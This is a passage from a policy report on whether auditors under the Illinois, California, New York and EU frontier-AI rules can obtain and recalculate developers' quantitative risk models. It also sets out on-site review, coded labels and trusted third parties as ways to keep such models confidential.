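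The Act does not require a quantitative risk model. Developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The definition of catastrophic risk sets a numerical threshold for harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) but not for likelihood, which only has to be "foreseeable and material". SaferAI's ransomware scenario would not qualify, because its damage comes from many separate attacks that cost about $0.8 million each, and because the Act counts a cyber attack only if the AI acts without meaningful human oversight.

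If a developer has a risk model, the auditor has a good argument for seeing it. The Act grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. The audit covers whether the developer follows its own framework, so a developer that promises a quantitative model in that framework has to deliver one. The audit also covers whether the developer complies with a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor could argue that checking a published probability against that ban requires recalculating it.

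The argument has limits, because the ban exempts statements that the developer made reasonably and in good faith. That would normally excuse an honest mistake with a solver setting. An auditor could also meet every requirement for the final report without recalculating anything. The report must cover compliance, deviations, internal controls, conflicts of interest and the audit's methods. Audits must follow generally accepted standards, but those offer little guidance on whether to recalculate. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, say that most AI risk management standards predate today's general-purpose systems. They leave recording and reporting out of their own survey of unsolved problems to keep its scope manageable.

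Developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". A summary can be machine-readable without containing any gates or probabilities, so this requirement falls short of requiring an exchange format. The penalties are also modest. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026), only the state's Attorney General can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

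#### California and New York

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, creates a class of officially recognised AI auditors called independent verification organizations. By 2028 a state agency must publish the criteria for recognising them, and applicants must list the metrics and methods they propose to use. But no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit, according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). BSA, a software industry group, had welcomed the August amendments that made this clear.

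SB 813 therefore gives nobody access to a risk model. It may affect recalculation mainly through the criteria, since the agency could ask applicants to show that they can rerun and requantify a developer's model. Developers also have a reason to volunteer, because an audit that follows a recognised standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if somebody sues over harm from an AI system. A companion law, AB 1405, passed on the same day and concerns the registration of AI auditors, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

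Sources disagree about whether New York's RAISE Act requires an independent audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups the amended Act with laws under which developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Latham & Watkins find no equivalent to the Illinois audit in New York or California. Capitol News Illinois (2026), however, reports that New York required one independent audit, when a developer first became large enough for the law to apply. The law firms are more likely to be right about the current text, and the news report may describe an earlier version. None of the three sources mentions a duty to recalculate a risk.

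#### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further than the American laws on risk modelling. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on developers who sign it to model systemic risks, which are roughly those that could cause harm on a large scale. Signatories also have to estimate how likely and how severe each risk is. The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) lets them give these estimates in words or numbers, so a rating such as "unlikely, high impact" can be enough. It also says signatories will often need to use at least state-of-the-art methods. If quantitative models became the state of the art, a rating in words would be harder to defend.

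According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories to the Code must let independent evaluators test their AI system, unless it is similarly safe to one that already complies or they cannot find a qualified evaluator. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists reproducibility as a scientific standard in its example of the framework that signatories need. A developer could apply that standard to its risk model, but the Code does not require outside evaluators to check the risk model.

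The Code is voluntary, according to a statement by its chairs on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but it helps developers meet mandatory duties in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026. Article 91 of the Act lets it request documents and any other information it needs to check compliance. Article 92 lets it evaluate an AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. A risk model would most naturally fall under Article 91, so the Commission could probably obtain the files on request, but neither article requires it to request or run them.

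The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary, and no binding law backs it. If a signatory refused an auditor access, the auditor could complain publicly but could not force the signatory to grant it.

### Confidential access

Developers have two serious reasons for keeping a risk model private. First, a list of minimal cut sets ranked by probability also shows the easiest ways to cause the harm. In the attack example, a criminal group could learn from it that bypassing the safeguards is more promising than looking for an unrestricted model. Second, the inputs may contain trade secrets, such as test results for an unreleased AI system.

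The first reason is stronger for some risks than for others. SaferAI published its estimates for every step of the ransomware attack, apparently without seeing much danger in doing so. A model of a biological attack might name the step at which most amateurs fail, and a developer would be right not to publish it. Neither reason justifies refusing all outside checks, because an auditor can examine a model without it being made public.

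#### Running the model on site

The auditor can run the model at the developer's premises. The Illinois Act lets developers insist that review take place there and restrict note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. It also exempts auditors' working papers from freedom of information requests if the papers reach the state authorities.

The audit is less independent when the computer, the software and the files all belong to the developer. The auditor should at least change some inputs without warning, which would expose a program that merely displays stored results. In the attack example, setting A to 1 should give 0.73, and setting D to 0 should give 0.42.

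The auditor also has to bring a second solver to requantify the model. The developer's security staff may refuse to install it unless both sides agree on it in advance. A ban on notes causes the most trouble when the auditor has to compare long lists of cut sets. One solution is for the auditor to run their own comparison script on site and take away only the number of mismatches.

#### Hiding the labels

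The developer can instead replace the names of events with codes and leave the gates and probabilities intact. An auditor who sees "E1 and (E2 or E3), or E4" can solve the model in any software and still get 0.478. The auditor can therefore check the calculation independently, but can check almost nothing about the inputs. Without the event names, the auditor can't judge whether 0.5 is a sensible probability for E2, whether E2 and E3 are independent, or whether the developer left out a cause.

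The developer has to use the same code for an event wherever it appears. In the attack example, A belongs to two cut sets. If A were coded as E1 in one and E5 in the other, the auditor's program would treat E1 and E5 as separate events and return 0.521 even if it used an exact method.

#### Relying on a trusted third party

A third party that both sides trust can examine the complete model and report only whether the published result holds. This protects the developer's secrets best, but the regulator and the public have to accept a conclusion they cannot check.

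The Illinois Act bars auditors and developers from having a financial interest in each other, and both it and California's SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the audit's result. But under the Illinois Act, the developer still chooses the auditor and pays for the audit every year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could remove that incentive by choosing the auditor itself and charging the developer.

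The published report offers some protection because Illinois requires it to describe the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed. This should show whether anyone opened the risk model. The developer may redact trade secrets and security details but must describe the kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows.

If a model is too dangerous to publish, a regulator could have one auditor examine the real names and inputs on site and a second team solve a coded copy elsewhere in different software. The on-site auditor should make the coded copy, because otherwise the developer could give the second team a different model.
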